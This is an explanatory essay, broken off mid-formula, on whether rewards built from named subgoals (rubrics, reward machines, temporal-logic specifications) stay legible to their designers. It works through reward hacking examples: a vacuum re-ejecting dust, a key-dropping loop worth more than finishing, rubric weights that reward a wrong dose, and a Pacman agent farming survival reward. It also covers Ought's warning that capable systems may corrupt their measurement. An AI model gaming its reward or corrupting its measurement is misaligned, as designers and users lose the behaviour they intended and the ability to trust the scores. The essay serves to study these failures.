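# Interpretable reward models: does a reward built from named subgoals stay legible to its designers?

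## Rewards, learned reward models and named subgoals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. After the system acts, a rule called the reward function produces a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it gets more reward in the future. Researchers have long used the method on games and simulated robots. Developers of large language models now use it to shape how those models answer questions, write code and carry out tasks.

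In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write, "Someone must program those reward functions". Engineers can collect human judgements, fit a neural network to them and use the network's output as the reward. Or they can name the conditions they care about, such as "has the key" or "states the correct dose", and compute the reward from those conditions by explicit rules.

### Policies, discounting and trial and error

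In the DoorKey task, a simulated agent has to reach a goal on a small grid. The goal is on the far side of a wall with a locked door, and the key is somewhere on the agent's side. At each step the agent can turn, move forward, pick up the key or unlock the door. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule that picks an action in each situation. In the standard version of the task, the agent receives zero reward at every step except the one that reaches the goal.

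Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward, but later reward usually counts for less. The engineers choose a discount factor between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by it once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth

0.9¹⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.35.

A short route to the goal is therefore worth more than a long one. A factor of exactly 1 switches discounting off.

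Q-learning, a classical algorithm, is a simple form of trial-and-error learning. The program keeps a table with an entry for every pair of situation and action, estimating how much discounted reward will follow. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one. After each step, the program moves the relevant entry part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the highest entry for the next situation. Over many runs, value spreads backwards from the goal towards the start. In DoorKey, this can't begin until the agent has happened to find the key, the door and the goal in a single run, because every reward before that is zero.

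Language models roughly fit the same scheme. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) compare the situation to the conversation so far and the actions to the pieces of text that the model generates. Typically, the training program samples several answers to one prompt, scores each, and adjusts the model so that the better-scoring answers become more likely. When a single score arrives at the end of the answer, discounting has little effect.

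### Rewards learned from comparisons

Some goals are hard to write down as a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that function would look like. People can still recognise a well-scrambled egg, so Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour.

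In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors watched two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call a tie or say they couldn't compare the two. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. A neural network, the learned reward model, was trained to score clips in line with these choices. The policy trained on those scores while new clips of its behaviour went back to the contractors. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula.

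The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If the network gives options A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two options score 2 and 1, the formula gives a chance of about 73 per cent that a person will prefer the first. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same chance, because only the difference enters the formula. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one will beat the other. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

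For language models, pairs of written answers to the same prompt replace the clips, with one answer chosen and the other rejected. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small final layer that outputs a single number instead of text.

If a learned reward model gives an answer a score of 4.1, that score means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that differences between rewards predict preferences, while the absolute value has no probabilistic meaning. Comparing the answer with one that scored 3.2 shows which ranks higher but does not explain the ranking.

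Each record in Christiano and colleagues' database holds two clips and the contractor's choice, but not the reasons for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the resulting score as standing for "whatever aspects of the response the annotator" was using. If raters liked accurate answers, and the accurate answers in the sample also happened to be long, a network that rewards length will fit the comparisons nearly as well as one that rewards accuracy.

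*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a hypothetical readout showing that 40 per cent of a high score came from helpfulness and 60 per cent from length. With that information, a designer would know at once what to fix. Ordinary reward models have no such readout, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that engineers still treated most reward models as black boxes.

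### Rewards computed from subgoals

A subgoal is a named intermediate condition that is either met or unmet and that counts towards the reward. A subgoal reward is a reward computed from subgoals by explicit rules.

One version of the key-and-door grid rewards named subgoals. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) give the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. They add 0.01 for each cell it moves closer to its next target and subtract 0.01 for each cell it moves away. The scheme is easy to read, and the agent no longer has to complete the whole sequence by luck before it learns anything.

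St-Arnaud and colleagues give that second benefit as their reason for using subgoals, which they describe as a common trick for speeding up learning. Similarly, Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted reward machines to expose the structure of the reward to the learning algorithm. Reward machines split a task, such as fetching coffee and delivering it to an office, into explicit stages. Neither group was mainly trying to make rewards readable to people, so if subgoal rewards are easy for people to inspect, that is partly a by-product.

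For language models the claim about human readers is much more direct. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, score answers against a rubric, a weighted list of written criteria. They describe the criteria as "modular, interpretable subgoals" and offer them as an alternative to "opaque reward modeling". One of their examples concerns a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts) for full correction, but correcting too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 to begin with. Four of the seven criteria carry most of the weight:

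| The answer … | Weight |
|---|---|
| applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | 5 |
| recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 |
| shows the calculation that leads to 780 mEq | 3 |

An answer's score on these four criteria is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of 17. An answer that meets everything except the explanation criterion gets 13/17, or 0.76. Unlike the 4.1 above, this score can be broken down by named criterion.

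Something still has to decide whether each condition holds. On the grid, a line of code can check whether the agent is carrying the key. In the medical case, another language model judges the answer against each criterion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as separating the specification of good behaviour from the assessment of whether a response shows it. The specification is in plain English, but a neural network makes the assessment, so some of the opacity has moved into the assessment.

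### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor. Cleanliness is hard to measure, so the designer might reward the amount of dust the machine collects. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a textbook example in which the vacuum cleaner ejects its dust and collects it again, which increases its reward without making the floor any cleaner.

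The dust count is a proxy reward, the reward that training optimises, as distinct from what the designer wants. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward while what the designer wants stays flat or gets worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On their account, a high proxy score goes along with real quality early in training, but heavy optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the score no longer tracks quality.

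Wang and colleagues apply this to both learned reward models and programmed checks. Each reduces something with many dimensions to a single number, so behaviours of very different worth can get the same score. A reward built from named subgoals still does this.

The key-and-door grid shows how easily this can happen. St-Arnaud and colleagues' agent has no action for putting the key down, but suppose it had one and received the 0.2 reward at every pickup. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.9, the small distance rewards are ignored, and the agent can reach the key after three steps, the door after six and the goal after ten. Finishing the task is then worth 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.71. Dropping the key and picking it up again every two steps, forever, is worth about 0.77. The best policy under this reward is to unlock the door first, for its one-time reward of 0.4,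 and then start the loop. This is worth about 0.81, and the agent never reaches the goal.

### Who reads a reward, and why

The designers of a reward include the engineer who writes it, the people who approve it for use and the people who audit it, some of whom may work outside the company. Gilbert and colleagues had this wider group in mind when they proposed Reward Reports, living documents that record what a system optimises for, the assumptions behind that choice, and how both change after release. They expected the reports to help a developer's staff understand puzzling behaviour and to inform outside monitoring and regulation.

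Reading a reward can help designers catch mistakes before training. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, argue for validating a learned reward before deployment because it may not represent what users want. If the reward is written rather than learned, designers can do some of this checking by hand. For example, they can find the key-dropping loop by checking whether the agent can collect the 0.2 twice.

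The medical rubric has a flaw that a careful reader could find the same way. Take an answer that applies the formula, shows the arithmetic, explains the need for a partial correction and then recommends the wrong dose. On the four criteria above it scores 12/17, or 0.71. An answer that gives the right dose and nothing else scores 0.29. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics describe an answer that misses an essential criterion, such as the dose, as invalid, but a weighted sum only docks it some points. (In training with explicit weights they used 1.0 for every essential criterion and 0.7 for every important one. Both scores come out the same.)

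Omissions are harder to spot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who designs a reward for a robot to reach its target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She doesn't think of lava, and there is none where the robot trains, but the robot later drives into some. A colleague reading Alice's list of terrains might have asked what other terrain the robot could meet, a question Alice didn't ask when she wrote the list.

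Designers also read a reward to diagnose problems after training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Months later, staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. They then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. OpenAI removed that reward, but GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause, had the same habit.

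The case is mixed evidence for named rewards. Having a separate reward for this trait helped OpenAI's staff, who could compare it with the others and see that it stood out. But the label "Nerdy personality" gave nobody a reason to expect goblins. OpenAI did not specify whether a learned model or a set of written criteria produced the score, so the episode does not show which would have been easier to diagnose.

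The question is whether designers who read a reward built from named subgoals know which behavior it actually rewards and can predict what training on it will produce, and whether they can do this better than designers who have only a learned reward model and its scores.

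## What "legible" means, and the argument that named subgoals provide it

Researchers often call subgoal rewards interpretable without explaining the word. *FORM* (2025), which presents a way to learn reward machines from an agent's experience, and Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, both describe reward machine specifications as "expressive" and "interpretable" without further explanation. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, comes closer to a definition, describing interpretability as how easily people can understand a reward function and diagnose problems with it. This leaves open what they have to understand. In practice the word covers at least four properties, and a reward can have some of them without the others.

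### Four meanings of "interpretable"

A reward is legible in the weakest sense if a person can read its text. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) includes a reward machine with three subgoals that a reader can follow without a background in machine learning. The agent has to reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle, and it gets a reward of 1 at the end.

People sometimes also use "legible" to mean that the names are grounded, so that "red triangle" is true only when the agent is at a red triangle, and always true then. Engineers usually write the detectors by hand, often using the simulator's internal data. To avoid that work, Parac and Ardon had a language model write the reward machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model (a network that takes images as well as text) judge from pictures which named events were true. The vision-language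 model makes mistakes, and a wrong label can move the machine to the wrong stage without changing the words on the diagram.

In a stricter sense, a reward is legible if the text describes the number that training actually maximises. Parac and Ardon's defence against labelling errors shows how the two can differ. Their program keeps a probability for every stage of the machine, rather than committing to one, and rewards the policy for changes in the expected total reward. If finishing the task earns a reward of 1, and a new image raises the probability that the agent has finished from 0 to 0.8, the policy receives 0.8. A second term, also estimated by the vision-language model, rewards progress towards the next event. The first term exactly matches the reward on the diagram when the labels are perfect, but otherwise the diagram shows an idealised version of the reward.

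Something similar can happen with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a score. One is the weighted sum described earlier. In the other, a language model judge is given the whole rubric and the answer, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, so how much each criterion counts depends on the judge. They found the weighted sum more interpretable, though the single rating gave the best results overall.

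In the most demanding sense, a reward is legible if someone can predict the agent's behaviour by reading it. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (2024) gives an example in which an agent must fetch coffee and mail and take both to an office. The reward allows either order, and which is quicker depends on where the agent starts. The specification is clear, but a reader would also need the map to predict which item the agent will fetch first.

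A reward should count as legible if a designer who reads it knows what earns it and can foresee what training on it will produce. To know what earns the reward, the designer needs readable text, grounded names and a match between the text and the optimised number. To foresee the result of training, the designer must also account for the environment and the training algorithm.

A legible reward is different from a legible policy, whose individual decisions a person can follow. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst reward that still has a set correlation with the proxy. In one version they restrict that worst-case reward to a weighted sum of known features, so a designer can read the weights and see where the policy is vulnerable. The policy is still an ordinary neural network, so a designer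 who reads the reward learns something about what training pushed the policy towards, but very little about how it picks its next action.

### Two hard cases

The standard DoorKey reward, which pays only at the goal, is very simple. The text is readable, the detector is a line of code, and training maximises exactly what the text describes. A designer can also foresee that a fully trained agent will reach the goal and, with discounting, take a short route. But the reward doesn't specify how the agent should get there, so if a bug let it walk through the locked door, the best policy would probably do so. Nor can the designer tell from the reward whether training will succeed, since the agent may never stumble on the goal. The reward is legible only about ends, which may be enough on a grid but would not be enough for a designer who cares how a model arrives at a drug dose.

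The opposite case is a long reward program in which every line is clear. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) extends reward machines so that they can store values and compare them later. In one example, an agent that moves north some distance must then move south the same distance. The paper also separates event definitions from the main specification, partly to make it more readable. Each rule is easy to understand, but a program that stores numbers can correspond to a machine with infinitely many states, which a reader can't check one by one.

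Rubrics have a finite version of this problem. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics contain 7 to 20 criteria. Twenty criteria, each met or unmet, allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns, and the reward ranks all of them. In training with explicit weights, an essential criterion counted 1.0 and an optional one 0.3, so an answer that meets four optional criteria but misses an essential one scores 1.2, while an answer that meets only the essential one scores 1.0. No single line of the rubric shows this, so a reader has to add up the weights to find it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general pattern, which the medical rubric also showed: a policy can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones.

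A reward for completing named subgoals may also fail to account for their order. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) trains language-model agents on tasks with subgoals such as "Check logs", "Verify DB state" and "Execute rollback". Part of the reward is the fraction of subgoals completed, and the whole reward drops to zero if the agent does something the rubric forbids. An agent that rolled back the database before checking the logs would still complete every subgoal, so it would get full marks unless the judge objected or the rubric forbade that order.

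### Sparseness as a stand-in for interpretability

Some researchers have tried to quantify interpretability. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) call a reward explicable if it is both informative, meaning that it speeds up learning, and sparse. They use sparseness "as a proxy for ease of interpretability" and measure it by counting the states in which at least one action earns a non-zero reward. A reward with fewer such states is sparser and gives a reader less to examine.

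It is hard to make a reward both informative and sparse. Potential-based shaping, a way of adding intermediate reward without changing the best policy, can make learning almost trivial. With the right added rewards, the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best one in the long run. But this usually requires a separate number for most of the states. Devidze and colleagues' method instead searches for the most informative reward within a limit on sparseness. It also guarantees that any policy that is optimal under the new reward is optimal under the original one. The method needs a teacher who already knows the original reward and its optimal policies, and few designers know both when they are training a system to do something new.

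Devidze later rated several families of reward on these properties. Four of them matter here:

| Type of reward | Preserves the best policy | Interpretable | Speeds up learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only on completion | yes | yes | no |
| Hand-written subgoals | no | yes | yes |
| Potential-based shaping | yes | no | yes |
| Structured rewards, such as logic-based ones | no | yes | no |

A "no" in the first column means the property isn't guaranteed. Hand-written subgoals can preserve the best policy, but they often don't. The ratings are Devidze's own judgements about the structure of each reward, and other researchers would probably dispute some of them. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues report that reward machines speed up learning a great deal. In the table, hand-written subgoals and logic-based rewards are rated "yes" for being interpretable and "no" for preserving the best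 policy, so on these ratings a designer can read such a reward easily and still be wrong about which policy it favours.

Sparseness is a poor measure even of readability. Jenner and Gleave point out that a reward can be non-zero everywhere and still be simple, for example if it takes one value in one region and another value elsewhere. They treat sparseness as sufficient for interpretability but not necessary. The key-and-door scheme described earlier adds or subtracts 0.01 for nearly every move, so it is far from sparse, yet one sentence can describe the whole rule. Sparseness is measured on the table of reward values, while designers mostly read the formula or program that generates the table.

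Sparsity is sufficient only for readability. A reward with a single non-zero entry is as sparse as a reward can be, but it is useless to the reader if the detector behind that entry fires in the wrong places. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) moved to a more flexible approach by letting an expert impose structural constraints on the reward. In their version of a key-collecting task, the reward is a small tree that branches on whether the agent has the key and whether it is at the key's or the goal's location. This structure is closer to what people mean by named subgoals.

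### The argument as five premises

The case for subgoal rewards can now be stated in full. Designers who use one can know what they are rewarding and foresee the result, because:

1. Designers understand the specification they read.
2. Each name in it is true in just the cases they have in mind.
3. What they read is what training optimises.
4. Reading it lets them foresee what training produces.
5. All this lasts as the reward grows and people revise it.

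The first premise is about people, and researchers can test it by asking readers questions about specifications. It's easy to take for granted because people nearly always find their own specifications clear.

Premise 2 can fail without anyone noticing, since the text doesn't change when the detector is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) offers a partial safeguard. Each criterion has a tag that determines how the program checks it. Where possible, the program extracts a value from the answer and compares it with a known target. A reader can then at least see which names depend on code and which depend on a model's judgement.

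Premise 3 fails when engineers add terms or replace the written rule with a judge's overall impression, as in the examples above. This is probably the easiest premise to check, because someone with access to the training code can compare it with the specification.

Premise 4 can fail even if the first three hold. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not in general prevent reward hacking. Jenner and Gleave point out that two rewards can have the same best policy but differ in how hard they are to learn from. Training may therefore find different policies under each, so a designer who has worked out the best policy on paper may still not know what training will produce.

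Premise 5 depends partly on how many criteria there are. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts, each with its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. That makes roughly 140,000 to 400,000 criteria, all written by a language model, so a designer can read any one of them but not all.

### The comparison with learned reward models

The argument usually comes with the claim that learned reward models do worse on every premise. For the first two, this is nearly true by definition, because the network has no text to understand and no names to ground. The comparison is less straightforward for premise 3. Training maximises the network's score, so that score is the reward, but there is a gap between the network and what designers can read, such as the instructions to raters and the raters' choices.

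To foresee what a learned reward will encourage, designers can always train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Jenner and Gleave call this expensive and brittle, because if the policy performs badly, it's unclear whether to blame the reward or the training. They also trained reward models on comparisons generated from very simple grid rewards, one of which was just 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The learned versions looked noisy and were hard to understand, even after an algorithm had simplified them. This is a fair comparison of written and learned versions of the same rewards, though on a toy problem, and the written versions were much easier to understand. On premise 5, refitting a network on new comparisons can change its scores on any input, while designers who edit one criterion can at least see which criterion changed.

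The comparative claim could be true even if some of the premises are false. A poorly grounded rubric may still be easier to inspect than a network with no criteria. Designers can't always choose between the two, though, as in the case of the egg-scrambling robot.

### Who makes the argument

Donnelly and colleagues come closest to stating the argument for reward machines. They complain that the usual black-box reward "provides no information about why rewards are given", and present reward machines as a remedy. They add that more precise task definitions help to prevent misspecified rewards, which is a step towards premise 4.

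Researchers who work on rubrics often base the claim on the reward formula. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores and concludes that this makes it interpretable and controllable. Designers can read the weights, but the score for each criterion often comes from another language model, so the formula supports premise 1 much better than premise 2. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026), which covers geometry problems, focuses more on grounding. It checks every intermediate subgoal against a known answer and contrasts this with learned reward models "that may hallucinate".

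*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives the broadest version of this argument. Its publisher, Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, distinguishes systems that people supervise step by step from systems trained to optimise final results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, even though it had never been launched before. Ought wants to trust AI systems on similar grounds. It expects that a capable enough system rewarded only for measured results will find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. People may be able to avoid this if they understand each component's role and have good reason to think the component fills it.

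Ought, however, wants more than a subgoal reward, because it wants the system to consist of parts that people understand, which means a legible policy. A subgoal reward can leave the policy as one large network. "Has the key" is also an outcome, though a smaller one than reaching the goal. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, raises this objection against process supervision in general. If an AI thinks privately and then prints the next step of a plan, the printed step is the outcome of a black-box process. Byrnes wants "a plan, not a hope", but the designers are hoping that the printed steps are the only process that matters.

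### The cost in performance

Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always beat a system of separate parts on any one metric, as it did in computer vision and language processing. Byrnes suggests that process supervision might limit very capable systems so much that they could do nothing significant. He is criticising a version by the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, in which auditors approve or reject proposed steps without seeing their results. If an AI designing an aeroplane proposes emailing a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel, the auditor has to recognise that step as the useful one among perhaps a thousand similar-looking proposals to reward it properly. That could take nearly as much knowledge as designing the aeroplane. The AI also couldn't act on good reasons that its auditors don't understand. Byrnes allows that process supervision may not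 make the systems of 2023 any less capable, and may even make them more so.

Subgoal rewards are less restrictive than this, since the agent can find its own way from one subgoal to the next. They can still hurt performance if training focuses too narrowly on the next subgoal. Toro Icarte and colleagues used two methods with the same reward machine to train a simulated cheetah-like robot to run back and forth between two points. When trained only to reach the next point, the robot learned to arrive at full speed and overshoot, and it completed about six laps. It completed nine with the method that also took account of what came afterwards, because it learned to brake before the turn. A standard algorithm that ignored the reward machine's structure did no better than random after 30 million steps, so even the narrower method was a large improvement.

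Lightman and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they trained reward models on the same sets of solutions with different kinds of feedback. Models trained on feedback about each step outperformed those trained on feedback about the outcome at every amount of data they tried. The step-level model was itself a neural network, so this result eases the worry about performance but doesn't show that anyone could read the reward.

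Theoretical results suggest that the advantage depends on the task. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that feedback on outcomes is not inherently much less efficient than feedback on each step, if the data cover the relevant situations well. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that outcome feedback requires more data by one factor of the horizon, the number of steps in the task. But if success requires every step to be right, the amount of data needed can grow as 2 to the power of the horizon. For a task with ten steps, these factors are 10 and 1,024. Mathematical proofs and locked-door puzzles are roughly like the second case, because one wrong step can spoil the result and the final score doesn't show which step was wrong.

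So subgoals needn't reduce performance, and on long tasks they may be the only practical way to learn. Ought's concession still matters for premise 5, because a team that starts with readable subgoals will be tempted to tune the weights and detectors against some overall benchmark. Ought warns that this "messes with the meaning of the components". Its example is MuZero, a game-playing system with separate networks for representing the situation, modelling how it changes and predicting what to do. Training optimises all three together for reward, so the "dynamics" network need not contain anything a person would recognise as the dynamics of the game. A subgoal's name could lose its meaning in the same way, even though the text of the reward stays as readable as before.

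## How reward machines and temporal logic turn subgoals into reward

Among subgoal rewards, reward machines have the most exact definition, so they are a good place to check what a designer can learn by reading one. Toro Icarte and colleagues start from a vocabulary, a set of named conditions that a program can detect. For the key-and-door task three are enough: K for "the agent is carrying the key", D for "the door is open" and G for "the agent is at the goal". A simple reward machine then has five parts:

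- a finite set of stages (the technical term is states)
- the stage in which every run starts
- a set of final stages, which end the run
- a transition function, which takes the current stage and the conditions that are true now, and gives the next stage
- a reward function, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number

At every step, the labelling function takes the old situation, the action and the new situation, and returns the set of conditions that hold, such as {K, D}. The machine receives only this set as input, not the grid.

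Here is a machine for the key-and-door task. In any case the table omits, the machine stays in its current stage and the reward is 0.

| Current stage | Condition | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | K | has key | 1 |
| has key | D | door open | 0 |
| door open | G | finished | 2 |

Suppose the agent starts next to the key and picks it up. The labelling function returns {K}, the machine moves from "no key" to "has key", and the agent receives a reward of 1. The agent then walks for two steps. K is still true, but the "has key" stage has no rule for K, so the reward is 0. On the next step the agent opens the door, the labelling function returns {K, D}, and the machine moves to "door open". Two steps later the agent reaches the goal and receives a reward of 2, and the run ends.

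K was true at all six steps but earned a reward only once, because the reward machine records what has already happened. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, so it can't distinguish a first pickup from a fifth. The policy also needs this record to choose good actions, so it is trained with the current stage as an extra input.

The stages also help the learning algorithm. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' coffee task, an agent may wander into the office before it has any coffee. A standard algorithm records that going to the office earned nothing. Their program also works out what the same step would have earned in every other stage, so even before the agent has ever found the coffee, it learns how to reach the office.

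In the full definition, each stage can output a whole reward function over raw situations and actions instead of a number. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine with a single stage can therefore express any ordinary reward function. A one-stage machine that outputs a neural network's score would count as a reward machine, even though nobody could read it. The format helps a reader only if the rewards are simple and the conditions have meaningful names.

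### From formulas to machines

Designers don't have to draw the stages themselves. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, propose that designers write the task in whichever formal language suits it and let a program translate the result into a reward machine. One such language is linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Three of them do most of the work:

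- "eventually A" is true if A holds now or at some later step
- "always A" is true if A holds now and at every later step
- "A until B" is true if B holds now or later, and A holds at every step before that

*Do It for HER* (2026) builds its version of the logic from two temporal operators, "until" and "next", and defines the others as abbreviations. "Eventually A" is short for "true until A", and "always A" means that "not A" never happens.

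In this language the key-and-door task is "eventually (K and eventually (D and eventually G))". The formula "(not D) until K" forbids an open door before the agent has the key. It also requires the agent to get the key at some point, which readers can easily miss. An English sentence containing "until" doesn't always need "until" in its formula. Camacho and colleagues translate "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" as "always (if it is night, the agent is in the shed)".

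In another of their examples, the agent has to build a bridge. It needs both wood and iron, in either order, and only then a visit to the factory. The formula is

eventually (wood and eventually factory) and eventually (iron and eventually factory).

The formula matches the English, although at first it seems to allow two separate visits to the factory, one after each material. Even then, the later visit comes after both materials.

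To turn it into a machine, one can ask after each event what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Each different answer becomes a stage. For example, once the agent has wood, it still has to use the factory, and it has to collect iron and then use the factory. The first of these is redundant, because any run that does the second also does the first. What remains is "iron, then factory". Repeating this for every event gives four stages and a final one:

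| Still needed | After wood | After iron | After factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| both materials, then factory | iron, then factory | wood, then factory | no change |
| iron, then factory | no change | factory | no change |
| wood, then factory | factory | no change | no change |
| factory | no change | no change | finished |

The last step is to add rewards, usually 1 for the transition that completes the formula and 0 for every other transition, as *Skill Machines* (2022) describes.

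The machine can be much larger than the formula. With two materials, the bridge machine has five stages. With ten materials in any order, it would need 1,025, one for each of the 2¹⁰ possible collections and a final one. In the worst case the growth is double exponential, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, though Camacho and colleagues note that existing translation tools work well in practice. A designer may therefore be able to read the formula but not the machine, and would have to trust the translation tool.

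An unfinished run can show that "eventually A" is true, but it can only show that "always A" is false, because a zombie may still turn up later. Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machine for the coffee task handles this by ending the run without reward as soon as the agent steps on a decoration and breaks it.

Even a correct translation doesn't guarantee that the best policy under the reward is the one most likely to satisfy the formula. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), which uses a logic with time limits and measured quantities, proves that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But in an unpredictable environment, there may be no such policy. *Skill Machines* avoids the problem by assuming that actions have fixed outcomes. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and there are two routes to the office. The risky route takes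 two steps and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so its expected return is 0.8 × 0.9², or about 0.65. The safe route always succeeds but takes ten steps, so its expected return is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A designer who reads "deliver the coffee and never break a decoration" would probably expect the agent to take the safe route, but the risky one has the higher expected return.

Some tasks don't fit in a reward machine. In one example from *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023), an agent has to visit a square marked A until the mark changes to B, then visit B, and then visit C exactly as many times as it visited A. A reward machine has a fixed number of stages, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. Bester and colleagues add a counter, and their machine needs only two stages and a final one. The diagram stays small, but as with the stored values in Donnelly and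 colleagues' machines, a reader can't check every case one by one.

### A loop that earns more than finishing

Without a machine, the key-dropping loop described earlier is a risk. Take a reward of 1 for every key pickup and 2 for reaching the goal, again with a discount factor of 0.9 and one pickup possible every two steps. If the agent picks up the key now and reaches the goal five steps later, the run is worth

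1 + 2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 2.18.

If it drops and retakes the key forever, the run is worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

So the best policy never opens the door.

The machine in the first table removes the repeated reward for dropping and retaking the key. After the first pickup, the machine is in the "has key" stage, where another pickup earns nothing. Dropping and retaking the key forever is now worth 1, and finishing is still worth 2.18.

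But if the agent drops the key, the machine stays in "has key", so the name of the stage is false. A careful designer might correct this by adding a transition from "has key" back to "no key" when K is false. The diagram then follows the world more closely, but the agent can now earn the 1 again by dropping the key and picking it up, and this loop is worth 5.26, as before.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe similar traps. An agent that gets extra reward for balancing a bicycle may ride in circles if turning towards its destination risks a fall. A robot footballer that gets extra reward for reaching the ball may favour touching it over scoring.

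Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, measured the effect in a small Pacman game. The agent wins by eating every food pellet before a ghost catches it. Winning earned 10 and losing cost 10 in all versions, and only the extra rewards differed. The table shows how often the agent won after different amounts of training:

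| Extra reward | 1,000 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The agent can eat each pellet only once, so the pellet reward can't produce a loop. But the agent can collect the survival reward at every step, and it learned to dodge the ghost instead of eating. Survival sounds like a sensible subgoal, since an agent that gets caught loses. In a drawing of the reward machine, the survival reward is an arrow that leads from a stage back to itself and gives a reward of 1 each time, and a reader who knows to look for such arrows would spot it.

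A reader who finds a cycle on the diagram also has to know whether the agent can go round it. The "dropped key" transition is harmless in a grid where the agent cannot put the key down.

### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without creating such loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number, the potential, to every situation. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

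γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

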